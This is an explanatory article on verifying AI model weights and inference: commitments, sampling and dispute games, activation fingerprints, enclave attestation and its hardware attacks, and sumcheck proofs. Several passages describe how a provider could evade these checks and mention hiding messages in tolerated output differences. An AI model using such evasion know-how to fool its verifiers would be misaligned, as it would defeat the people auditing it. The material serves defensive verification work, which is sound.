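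These methods cover only part of what models learn from. C2PA manifests can be embedded in plain text, but this is voluntary, and most text on the web has no credential. Balan and colleagues reported in 2025 that no microphone on the market signed its recordings, so researchers working on proofs of audio edits had to simulate one that did.

A camera will sign a photo of a scene that actors have staged, or of a generated picture shown on a high-quality screen. In both cases the signature is genuine and the file is unaltered. C2PA deliberately leaves people to judge the content, and its guiding principles rule out rating provenance data as "good" or "bad".

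## How does a commitment fix a model or dataset without revealing it?

The simplest commitment is a hash that includes a *salt*, a secret random value. To commit to data $m$, the committer picks a random 256-bit salt $s$ and publishes

$$C = H(s \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256 and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. To open the commitment, the committer reveals $s$ and $m$, and anyone can recompute the hash.

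The salt matters when the data are easy to guess. Twenty yes/no questions have only $2^{20}$ possible answer keys, about a million, so a laptop could hash them all within seconds and find the one that matches an unsalted hash. With a salt, the guesser would also have to guess 256 random bits.

A plain hash of a model's weights reveals some information, even though nobody can guess the weights from it. Someone with a leaked copy could hash it to confirm that it is genuine, and anyone could see that two products with the same digest use the same weights. This is an advantage if the weights are public. *Sable* uses an unsalted commitment so that anyone can recompute it from the published model.

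According to Balan and colleagues, a provider can open its commitment for a regulator, or keep it closed and prove to users that the answers they receive are consistent with it. A salted hash is awkward for both uses because a regulator who asked about one document would have to receive the entire dataset, and proving facts about hashed data takes a lot of computation.

### One document in a million

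A *Merkle tree* lets the developer reveal committed items one at a time. For a dataset of $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) documents, the developer hashes each document, then hashes the digests in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single 32-byte digest remains after 20 rounds. The developer publishes this digest, called the *root*, as the commitment.

With only four documents, whose digests are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

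$$H\bigl(H(h_1 \| h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \| h_4)\bigr).$$

To show that document 3 is in the dataset, the developer reveals the document, $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$. The verifier hashes the document, combines it with the other two values and checks that the result equals the root. In the tree of a million documents, a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and for a trillion items it takes 40 hashes. To pass off a document that wasn't in the dataset, the developer would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

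In the small example, the verifier sees $h_4$ and can use it to test guesses about document 4, so each leaf needs its own salt. Song builds each leaf of a tree that records a model's computation by hashing together a label marking it as a leaf, its address, a salt and the value. The label prevents a cheat from presenting a pair of hashes from higher up the tree as an item.

A developer may instead want to show that a document, such as an exam question, is absent from its training set. If the leaves are in arbitrary order, the developer would have to open all of them, because the question could be in any unopened leaf. Sorting the leaves by the documents' digests avoids this. The verifier works out where the question's digest would go, and the developer opens the two adjacent leaves on either side. There is no leaf between them, so the question isn't in the training set. This takes two paths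 through the tree, or at most 1,280 bytes of hashes.

The proof is convincing only if the whole tree is sorted. A dishonest developer could put the question out of order at the far end, and the proof would still show the same two neighbours. An auditor could check the order once by looking at every digest, or the developer could prove it in zero knowledge. The sorting digests also have to be unsalted so that the verifier can work out where the question belongs, which means each absence proof reveals two digests that people can test guesses against. The proof also covers only an exact match, since adding a space to the question changes its digest.

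### Turning weights into a polynomial

Merkle trees are less useful for checking that a computation used the right weights throughout. If someone altered one weight in a model with 400 billion, a verifier who opened 1,000 weights at random would have a 1 in 400 million chance of finding the altered one. A *polynomial commitment* solves this by encoding the table of weights as a polynomial, so that changing one weight changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere.

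Take a table of four weights, 5, 2, 7 and 1, and label their positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Exactly one polynomial takes these values at these positions and has no squares or higher powers of $x$ or $y$:

$$f(x, y) = 5 + 2x - 3y - 3xy.$$

The polynomial $f$ is called *multilinear* because no variable in it is raised to a power above 1. It also has values at points outside the table, such as $f(3, 4) = -37$. Changing the last weight from 1 to 2 would change that value to $-25$.

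For a table of $2^n$ weights, the polynomial has $n$ variables, and its value at a point $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ is

$$\tilde{w}(r) = \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} w(x) \prod_{j=1}^{n} \bigl( r_j x_j + (1 - r_j)(1 - x_j) \bigr).$$

A model with 400 billion weights needs 39 variables, with zeros in the unused positions.

The developer commits to this polynomial, and the verifier then picks a random point $r$. The developer replies with a value $v$ and a proof that $v = \tilde{w}(r)$. Proofs about neural networks rely on this step because a technique called *sumcheck* can reduce a claim about all the weights to a claim about the polynomial's value at one point.

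The verifier must pick the point after the developer has committed. If the developer knew in advance that the point would be (3, 4), it could commit to the weights 5, 5, 7 and 3, which also give $-37$.

The point must also come from a large enough set. The calculations use remainders modulo a prime $p$, and the polynomials of two different tables agree on at most a fraction $n/p$ of all points. *Sable* uses a 31-bit prime for speed. With $n = 39$ variables, the fraction could be as high as 1 in 55 million, and a cheating prover could keep trying until it succeeded. *Sable* therefore picks the points for its commitment from a larger number system with about $2^{248}$ elements.

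### Three families of polynomial commitment

*Pairing-based* commitments use an operation on elliptic curves, called a pairing, that lets a verifier check certain multiplications without seeing the numbers. Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Linear Tree Commitment-based Ownership Protection for Distributed Machine Learning*, give a version for multilinear polynomials. Someone first picks a secret random point $a$ and publishes the values $g^{Y_k(a)}$, where $g$ is a fixed point on the curve and $Y_k(a)$ is the product that multiplies the $k$-th weight in the formula for $\tilde{w}(a)$. The developer can then compute

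$$C = \prod_k \bigl( g^{Y_k(a)} \bigr)^{w_k} = g^{\tilde{w}(a)}$$

without learning $a$. The commitment is thus a disguised value of the polynomial at a point that nobody is supposed to know. Anyone who did know $a$ could find other weights with the same value there, as in the example with (3, 4), and break the commitment. This is why pairing-based schemes need a *trusted setup*. Usually many people each contribute part of the secret, and the scheme is safe if at least one of them destroys their part. The formula also has no random term, so people could test guesses against $C$ as they can against an unsalted hash. A hiding version adds one.

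*Discrete-logarithm* commitments assign each weight its own random curve point, with no known relation between the points. These commitments need no trusted setup because there is no secret to destroy. The opening proof is short, but the work of checking it grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is a serious drawback for a large model.

*Hash-based* commitments encode the table with an error-correcting code and put the result in a Merkle tree. *Sable* uses a Reed-Solomon code that doubles the table's length. Tables that differ in even one weight then have encodings that differ in more than half their positions, so a verifier can catch most kinds of cheating by checking a modest number of random positions. The proofs are large because each opened position needs its own path through the tree.

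The table gives typical sizes for opening a polynomial with 39 variables at one point, assuming 48-byte curve points for pairing-based schemes and 32-byte points for those based on discrete logarithms.

| Family | Trusted setup | Size of one opening | Secure against quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based | Yes | About 2 KB | No |
| Discrete-logarithm | No | About 2.5 KB | No |
| Hash-based | No | Hundreds of kilobytes to many megabytes | Believed to be |

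A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, which would break the binding property of the first two families. A developer with one could open an old commitment to different weights, though the original weights would stay hidden if the commitment included a random term. Hash-based commitments are therefore safer for records that may be needed in a dispute decades from now.

### Linking the proof to the commitment

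Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Artemis*, point out that a zero-knowledge proof of inference is not much use on its own. Because it hides the weights, the provider could have used any model. A *commit-and-prove* system adds the missing link by proving two statements about the same hidden weights $w$:

$$f_w(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad C = \mathrm{Com}(w, s).$$

The first statement is that the model with these weights turns input $x$ into output $y$. The second is that the published value $C$ is a commitment to these weights with random value $s$.

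The obvious method is to recompute the commitment inside the proof. This takes a lot of computation because commitments and proof systems usually rely on different kinds of arithmetic, so each operation in the commitment takes many operations in the proof. Some hash functions, such as Poseidon, are designed for use inside proofs, but even these are slow for millions of weights. Lycklama and colleagues found that, for some models, this check took more than 90% of the proving time with existing methods.

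A better method uses the proof system's own internal commitment, which already covers the weights along with the rest of the computation. The prover then only has to show that the internal and published commitments contain the same weights. An earlier design, Lunar, does this but assumes that the weights are stored together in order, whereas efficient proofs scatter them across a large grid. For MobileNet, a small image model, Lunar needs 20 proofs to realign the weights and another 20 to link them. It also needs a trusted setup.

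Artemis replaces all of this with one comparison. It treats the weights as the coefficients of an ordinary polynomial, $w(X) = w_0 + w_1 X + w_2 X^2 + \cdots$, and works as follows:

1. The prover commits to the weights it is using inside the proof and, separately, to a random number $\mu$.
2. The verifier picks random numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
3. Inside the proof, the prover computes $\rho = \mu + \alpha \, w(\beta)$.
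4. The prover combines the published commitment with the commitment to $\mu$, opens the result at $\beta$ and shows that the value is also $\rho$.

If the two sets of weights differ, the chance that both calculations give the same $\rho$ is negligible. The number $\mu$ masks $w(\beta)$, which would otherwise reveal something about the weights in every proof. Without $\alpha$, a cheating prover could cancel the difference between the two sets by committing to a carefully chosen polynomial in place of $\mu$.

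Step 3 takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. In Lycklama and colleagues' own measurements, Artemis reduced the overhead of commitment checks for VGG, an image model, from 11.5x to 1.1x. If these figures compare total proving time with and without the check, the check's share of that time fell from about 91% to 9%. Artemis doesn't need a trusted setup, but step 4 works only if the published commitment can be added to another one. Pairing-based and discrete-logarithm commitments allow this, but Merkle roots don't, so a developer who wants protection against quantum computers can't use Artemis with the hash-based schemes described above.

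By late 2026, some systems avoided the separate check by publishing the commitment in the format that their proofs already used. *Sable* uses the same kind of commitment for the weights and the computation's intermediate values. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about trained language models, computes its weight commitment once for each saved version of the model and reuses it in every audit. But such a commitment works with only one proof system. A developer who wanted to prove a model's fairness with one system and its answers with another would still need something like Artemis to show that both proofs were about the same weights.

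### Commitments that wear out

A provider may use the same weight commitment in millions of proofs, whereas a developer opens a salted hash once. If each proof reveals a little about the weights, someone can collect the proofs and reconstruct the model.

*Sable*, which is meant for public weights, shows how quickly this could happen. It stores weights in columns of up to $2^{23}$ numbers and encodes such a column as $2^{24}$ symbols, grouped four to a leaf. That makes $2^{22}$ leaves, and every proof opens 153 of them at random. Any half of the symbols are enough to recover the whole column by solving linear equations. After $T$ proofs, a collector expects to have seen a fraction

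$$1 - e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

of the leaves, which reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. Every proof opens every column, so a bigger model with more columns would not last longer. At a million proofs a day, a provider would give away its weights in under half an hour, provided someone collected all the proofs.

The usual remedy is to mix random numbers into each column before encoding it. The opened symbols then reveal nothing about the weights until the openings have used up the randomness. According to *Sable*, FlashProve's commitment hides the weights this way but can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At the speed *Sable* quotes for FlashProve, one GPU would take nearly five years to prove that many full batches, but a thousand GPUs would take less than two days. After reaching the limit, the provider would need a new commitment, and users would need evidence that it contained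 the same weights.

A designer who doesn't know how many proofs to expect can't know how much randomness to add. Lycklama and colleagues found this problem in VerITAS, the system for proving edits to photographs. VerITAS is described as zero-knowledge, but each proof reveals values of the committed polynomial. Artemis avoids the leak by using a fresh $\mu$ for each proof.

Song claims to have removed the limit for hash-based commitments too. In FlashProve-Next, the provider opens the encoded weights inside another zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees them. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who lists the proof that the fastest version is zero-knowledge as unfinished.

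### Valid commitments to the wrong thing

A binding commitment can still contain invalid data. *Sable*'s security proof assumes that every weight lies between −127 and 127. With larger numbers, a wrong calculation could still be correct modulo the prime. Anyone can check that public weights are within the range, but a developer with secret weights would need to supply an extra proof of this for each release.

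Someone can also copy a commitment. Xie and colleagues consider workers who train a model together, one of whom might claim credit by presenting another's commitment as their own. Their scheme ties each worker's proofs to that worker's secret key and records the claims on a blockchain, where the dates show who made a claim first.

A developer could also give one commitment to a testing body and a different one to its customers, which cryptographers call *equivocation*. Each commitment is binding and passes every check, so the two groups can detect the deception only by comparing their commitments. If there is a public log of commitments, both groups can refuse any commitment that isn't in it. The log can be a Merkle tree, which lets its operator prove that it contains a given entry and that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. The operator could still show different logs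 to different people, so independent monitors need to compare the roots they see.

Even if the log is kept honestly, a developer can commit to 100 models, wait for the test results and then open only the commitment to the best one. The log would show the other 99 commitments, and the testing body can prevent this selection by requiring the developer to name one commitment before the test.

That commitment has to come before anyone chooses the test and cover more than the weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer also fixes the circuit, the set of equations that describes the model's computation, before the auditor reveals the test texts. Otherwise the developer could keep the committed weights and switch to a circuit tailored to those texts. *Sable* similarly requires a public registry to publish a digest of the model's scaling factors and lookup tables with the release, because a server that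 supplied the digest itself could choose any tables.

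## What can be checked by re-running a computation or by trusting a chip's signed report?

A commitment to a model's weights doesn't show that a provider used those weights to produce an answer. Someone who has the weights can check by running the same input again and comparing the results. Someone who doesn't have them may be able to rely on a chip that signs a report of what it ran. Both methods take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but they require more trust.

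### Checking a random sample

Repeating all of a provider's work would double the computation, so a checker usually repeats a random sample of steps. The provider first saves the state after each step, meaning all the numbers needed to continue from there, and commits to the states with a Merkle tree. The checker picks the steps only after this commitment, so the provider can't know in advance which ones it must do honestly. For each chosen step, the provider opens the states before and after it, and the checker repeats the step from the first state and compares the result with the second.

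If a fraction $p$ of the steps is false, $k$ random checks catch at least one false step with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If 1% of the steps are false, 100 checks find at least one false step 63% of the time, and 300 checks do so 95% of the time. These odds are almost the same for a billion steps as for a million. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies the same formula to a provider's answers. If the provider misreports one answer in a thousand, a checker who re-runs 3,200 answers has a 96% chance of finding a misreported one. For a large model and answers of typical length, re-running that many takes about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that Cankaya estimates for a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers.

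Sampling is much worse at catching rare cheating. If only one step in a million is false, 300 checks find it 0.03% of the time. That one false step may be enough to change the final answer, even if the provider does every later step correctly. Sampling therefore works best against a provider that cheats on a large share of its work to save money.

Fines can make up for a low rate of checking. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a deposit a provider must risk for honesty to pay better than using a cheaper model. If cheating saves a dollar per request and the provider expects to be caught 5% of the time, the fine has to exceed $20.

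### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If two providers run the same computation and get different results, a referee can find a false step without sampling. Suppose both have committed to a million states, and they agree on the starting state but not the final one. The referee asks each for its hash of the state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the providers diverge somewhere in the second half; otherwise, they diverge in the first. The referee then searches that half the same way. Since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, about 20 rounds are enough to find a single step where the providers agree on the state before but not the state after. The referee re-runs that step, and any provider whose result is wrong loses.

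In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) credit this search to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum and adapt it to neural networks. Its main advantage over a majority vote is that the correct result wins if even one provider is honest. But if every provider gives the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the error goes undetected. Arun and colleagues worry that this could happen through collusion or shared faults, for example if two providers rent machines in the same data centre. The client also pays for the computation at least twice.

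The state of a neural network in training can take up many gigabytes. Hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, so hashing after each of a million training steps would take nearly six months. Verde's providers save far fewer states and send the referee up to about 100 hashes at a time. They then re-run only the stretch where their hashes first differ, saving states more often within it. At 100 hashes a round, three rounds are enough for a million steps, and each provider repeats only about 1% of its original work.

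Verde then narrows the dispute to a single operation within the step, such as one matrix multiplication. Each provider lists the operations with hashes of their inputs and outputs. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs were, the referee can settle this using the model's published structure and the hashes. The referee has to run the operation only if the providers agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

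### Why honest runs disagree

Two honest providers can also get different numbers, and the referee would then wrongly blame one of them. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

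A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and a GPU divides this work among many small processing units. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the *kernel* (the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU) and the *batch size* (the number of requests the GPU processes together). Because of rounding, a different order can change the result by a tiny amount. This occasionally changes which token gets the highest score, and the rest of the answer can then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in the choice of words, and gave 80 different answers.

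Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that re-running a language model can give different results because the load on the server varies. This changes the batch size, and the server then uses a different order of additions. The lab argues that a common explanation, that the processing units finish in an unpredictable order, does not apply because a typical run of a language model contains no operation where this matters.

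Cankaya's experiments support this. Repeated runs nearly always agreed to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were fixed. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose kernels added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Two A100s from different cloud companies also agreed, but an A100 and the newer H100 did not, because the two generations group their additions differently.

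### Making the arithmetic repeatable

One remedy is to make every chip add in the same order. Verde's RepOps library does this, but in Arun and colleagues' own tests it made inference 98% slower for a model with 8 billion weights on an A100. For a model with 1 billion weights, the slowdown was 58% on an A100 and 218% on the much smaller T4. RepOps also works only on a single GPU and at a higher precision than most providers use.

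The overhead has since fallen for the narrower problem of getting the same result at any batch size. According to Cankaya, kernels from Thinking Machines Lab that do this reduced throughput by about 20%, and DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the ones it built for its V4 models in 2026. These kernels don't make different types of chip produce the same result.

In Cankaya's own solution, the checker runs an emulator on ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs, and the provider's software stays unchanged. Tested on parts of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the emulator matched the real chips bit for bit in almost every case. It failed on the H100 with a 100-token prompt, where about 38% of the numbers from one operation were wrong because NVIDIA's software had switched to an unpublished kernel. Cankaya tested the complete model only on an A100 and with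 short texts. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the leading systems.

For this to work, the provider has to record every run's chip type, exact weights, software versions, batch size and division of work among GPUs. Emulation is also slow. Cankaya estimates that repeating the 3,200 answers within a day would take at least 30 server processors, and that a larger sample of very long texts would take thousands.

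Cankaya wants outputs to match exactly because the intended use is checking arms-control-style agreements between rival countries. If a checker accepts small differences, a dishonest operator can choose among the acceptable outputs to send hidden messages or disguise the effects of unreported work.

### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

For a customer who only wants to know whether a provider is running the advertised model, a close match may be enough. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, turn some of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, into a compact fingerprint:

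1. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the activations of the model's last layer and keeps the 128 largest. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through these values at their positions in the layer, and sends the coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations of a model with 8 billion weights.
3. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, recovers the provider's values from the polynomial and compares them with its own.

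A computer stores each of these values in a form similar to scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and a mantissa for the digits. The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest runs on different chips and kernels never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The check raised no false alarms and missed no changes, although Ong and colleagues had chosen the thresholds after studying the errors in some of the same tests. For a model with 13 billion weights, creating the fingerprint took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and the check took 81 milliseconds.

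Subtler changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues expect difficulty detecting slight extra training or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC misses changes such as quantisation because it uses one threshold for all models. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection, and they calibrate the test separately for each model. It distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly after two tokens, while sending 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods.

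Fingerprints of activations show that a text has passed through the model, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a small model, run the large one over the finished text and send a valid fingerprint. This can save money, since models often process a finished text three to five times faster than they write one, according to Karvonen and colleagues. They nevertheless argue that the provider would save nothing, because it still has to run the large model.

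Their other method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. A language model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The server adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called the *temperature* $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a *seed*, a starting number that determines the whole random sequence. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, the checker can compute how far the provider's token $t$ fell short of the winner:

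$$\max_i (\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

The gap is zero if both would choose the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time in honest runs. The checker averages the gap over many tokens. It took about 300 tokens to detect a 4-bit copy and up to 5,000 to detect subtler changes. The provider does no extra work because the checker uses the answer itself as evidence. The method is less sensitive if honest providers use several types of GPU. Its standard version couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0 with one Qwen model.

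Yao and colleagues' TAO combines tolerance with the dispute game. A provider commits to its answer, which stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. Challengers re-run the model and check whether each operation's output falls within error limits measured on four types of GPU. On the models tested, the dispute took 11 to 13 rounds and required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one run. An undisputed answer took 0.3% longer than usual.

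The referee can check the final operation against a mathematical bound on the rounding error. But such bounds are 100 to 1,000 times looser than the errors that occur in language models, and attackers who knew them changed the result in up to 2.4% of attempts on one model. The measured limits stopped every attempt, but applying them requires a committee vote, and users have to trust that most of the committee's members are honest.

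Re-running a computation requires the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. If the weights are secret, the developer must find a checker it trusts with them, and users must trust that checker's verdict. The developer can at least open its public commitment to show the checker that the weights match it. The checker also needs the prompts and answers, which may be private.

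### A chip that signs what it runs

*Confidential computing* lets a program run in a protected area of a chip, called a *trusted execution environment* or *secure enclave*, which the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. As Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the chip can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. The process works roughly like this:

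1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a program starts, the chip hashes it along with the surrounding software. This hash is called a *measurement*. The program can in turn hash the weights as it loads them and refuse any that don't match the expected digest.
3. The user sends a fresh random number. The chip puts the number and the measurement in a report and signs it, often with a separate attestation key that the chip's own key vouches for.
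4. The user follows the certificates from that key back to the manufacturer, checks that nobody has revoked them, and compares the random number and the measurement with the expected values.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report. The expected measurement has to come from someone who has examined the program, because the user cannot learn what a program does from its hash alone. A large model runs mostly on GPUs, so the user needs attestation from the GPU as well as the main processor.

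The chip runs the model as usual. The extra work is mainly encrypting memory and data passing between the processor and the GPU, so the slowdown depends on how much data moves. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of researchers in this field, says that current versions are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

Attestation can also control who gets a model. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. The developer sends the encrypted weights and lists the conditions for decrypting them. The customer's machine requests a random challenge from a *key broker* and returns a signed report containing the challenge, the measurement and a key for encrypting the reply. If the certificates, signatures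 and measurement pass the broker's checks, the broker encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that protected program can read it.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests cover the protocol's logic but not the hardware. The standard lets developers withdraw access later, but that wouldn't recover weights a customer had already extracted.

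### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD systems using a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Someone with such a key could run an AI model without protection and still pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, were disclosed weeks earlier but worked only on an older type of memory.

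The DDRop attack followed in September 2026. It uses a device that costs less than $200 to make the processor read old data as if it were new. The memory is encrypted, but the processor can't detect whether its contents are current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's system as more limited. A simple software update can't fix the problem.

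Intel and AMD replied that DDRop falls outside the threats their products are meant to stop, because the attacker needs physical access. Neither planned a fix for TEE.fail, SC Media reported in 2025. Excluding physical attacks makes sense if the threat is a remote hacker or another customer on the same server, but it does little for a user who suspects the provider of model substitution, since the provider owns the machine or can choose who does. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which a provider already has. The Weight Custody Manifest faces the same problem, because the developer is trying to protect the weights from the customer who runs the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests sealed enclosures that prevent or record tampering.

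Some attacks don't require physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack that let a dishonest cloud company read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. It worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates, so users also need to check that a report comes from an updated machine.

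A genuine report can mislead too, because it identifies the software but not the machine's location. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker could let a user verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems.

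### Choosing between re-running, hardware and proof

Re-running is the natural choice for an open model. A customer can send a provider some prompts with the randomness turned off and replay the answers on a trusted machine, as Karvonen and colleagues did with companies serving a small Llama model. For a secret model, a user who trusts the manufacturer and believes nobody has tampered with the machine may accept a chip's signed report. A zero-knowledge proof suits cases where the weights must stay secret and the user trusts neither a checker nor the hardware.

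| Method | Whom the user has to trust | Who sees the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample | The checker, unless it is the user | The provider and the checker | One extra run per checked answer, plus any fingerprints |
| Dispute game | At least one honest provider or challenger; in TAO, sometimes most of a committee | Everyone who runs the model | At least two full runs in Verde; in TAO, about half a run to one and a quarter runs per dispute |
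| Chip's signed report | The manufacturer, whoever examined the program, and anyone with physical access to the machine | The protected program, if the hardware holds | Encryption; not yet practical for the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody involved in the computation, but the mathematics and checking software must be sound | The provider | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time for FlashProve |

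## How can a neural network's computation be turned into a proof?

A proof of a model's answer is useful only if checking it takes much less work than running the model. Running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication.

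Suppose a server multiplies $A$ by $B$ and returns the product:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The user picks a random vector, say $r = (1, 10)$. Multiplying $B$ by $r$ gives (65, 87), and multiplying $A$ by that gives (239, 543). The user then multiplies the server's product by $r$ and gets (239, 543) again. If the server had put 51 in place of 50, the second number would have been 553, and the user would have noticed.

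Each of these three steps multiplies a matrix by a single column, which is far less work than multiplying two matrices. One of the larger matrix products in Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model that *Sable* covers, takes about 580 billion multiplications for a text of 4,096 tokens. Checking that product with Freivalds' test takes about 276 million, or 2,100 times fewer.

The server must not know $r$ in advance. If it did, it could change 43 to 53 and 50 to 49, and the second number would still be 543. If the user picks each entry of $r$ at random from $p$ possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$.

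The test has one serious drawback: the user needs both matrices, and one of them contains the weights. Sumcheck avoids this.

### Sumcheck by hand

For example, a layer with activations 3 and 5 and weights 2 and 4 outputs $3 \times 2 + 5 \times 4 = 26$. The prover has already made a polynomial commitment to the weights and wants to convince the verifier that the output is correct without revealing them.

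First, turn each pair into a line that has the first value at $X = 0$ and the second at $X = 1$. The activations become $3 + 2X$ and the weights $2 + 2X$. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover multiplies the lines and sends the result, $g(X) = 6 + 10X + 4X^2$.
2. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26$.
3. The verifier picks a random point, say 7, and computes $g(7) = 272$.
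4. The verifier works out that the activations' line is 17 at this point. The prover opens the weight commitment at the same point, which gives 16. Since $17 \times 16 = 272$, the verifier accepts.

A prover that claims 27 can't send $g$, because $g(0) + g(1)$ is 26, so it has to send a different quadratic, $h$. The difference $h - g$ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, so it has at most two roots, by a theorem Katz states at the start of *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*. Therefore $h$ and $g$ agree at no more than two points, and the check in step 4 fails at every other point.

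These calculations use a *field*, usually the remainders modulo a prime. In a field of 97 elements, the liar could send $h(X) = 62 - 5X + 5X^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 124, which leaves a remainder of 27, as the lie requires. It agrees with $g$ at 7 and 8, so the verifier would miss the lie at those two points and catch it at the other 95. That gives the liar a 2% chance of success, which is far too high. *Sable* picks its sumcheck points from a field with about $2^{124}$ elements, where the chance is about 1 in $10^{37}$.

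Longer lists need more variables. For a list of $2^n$ numbers, the protocol takes $n$ rounds, and in each round the prover sends a quadratic in one variable. The verifier checks that the quadratic's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, and the quadratic's value at a random point becomes the next claim. *The Sum-check Protocol*, from a16z crypto, describes this as reducing a sum over all $2^n$ inputs to an evaluation at one input. For two lists of 8,192 numbers each, the verifier reads 13 quadratics and needs one value from each list's polynomial.

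Checking a matrix product reduces to the same problem. The verifier picks a random row point and a random column point, say 2 and 3. Extending the rows of $A$ as lines and evaluating them at 2 gives $-1 \times (1, 2) + 2 \times (3, 4) = (5, 6)$. Doing the same with the columns of $B$ at 3 gives $(8, 10)$. The matching value of $AB$ is 100, which equals $5 \times 8 + 6 \times 10$. Sumcheck can then handle this claim about two short lists in place of the claim about the entire product.

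### From one layer to the next

In step 4 above, the verifier could compute 17 because it had the activations. In a deep network, it has only the prompt and the answer. The inner activations are the outputs of earlier layers, and sending them all to the verifier would be slow and would reveal information about the weights.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solved this problem in 2008 with a protocol now called GKR. The verifier treats "the activations' polynomial equals 17 at the point 7" as a new claim, and the prover proves it with another sumcheck about the previous layer. This repeats layer by layer, from the model's answer back to the prompt, whose polynomial the verifier can evaluate itself.

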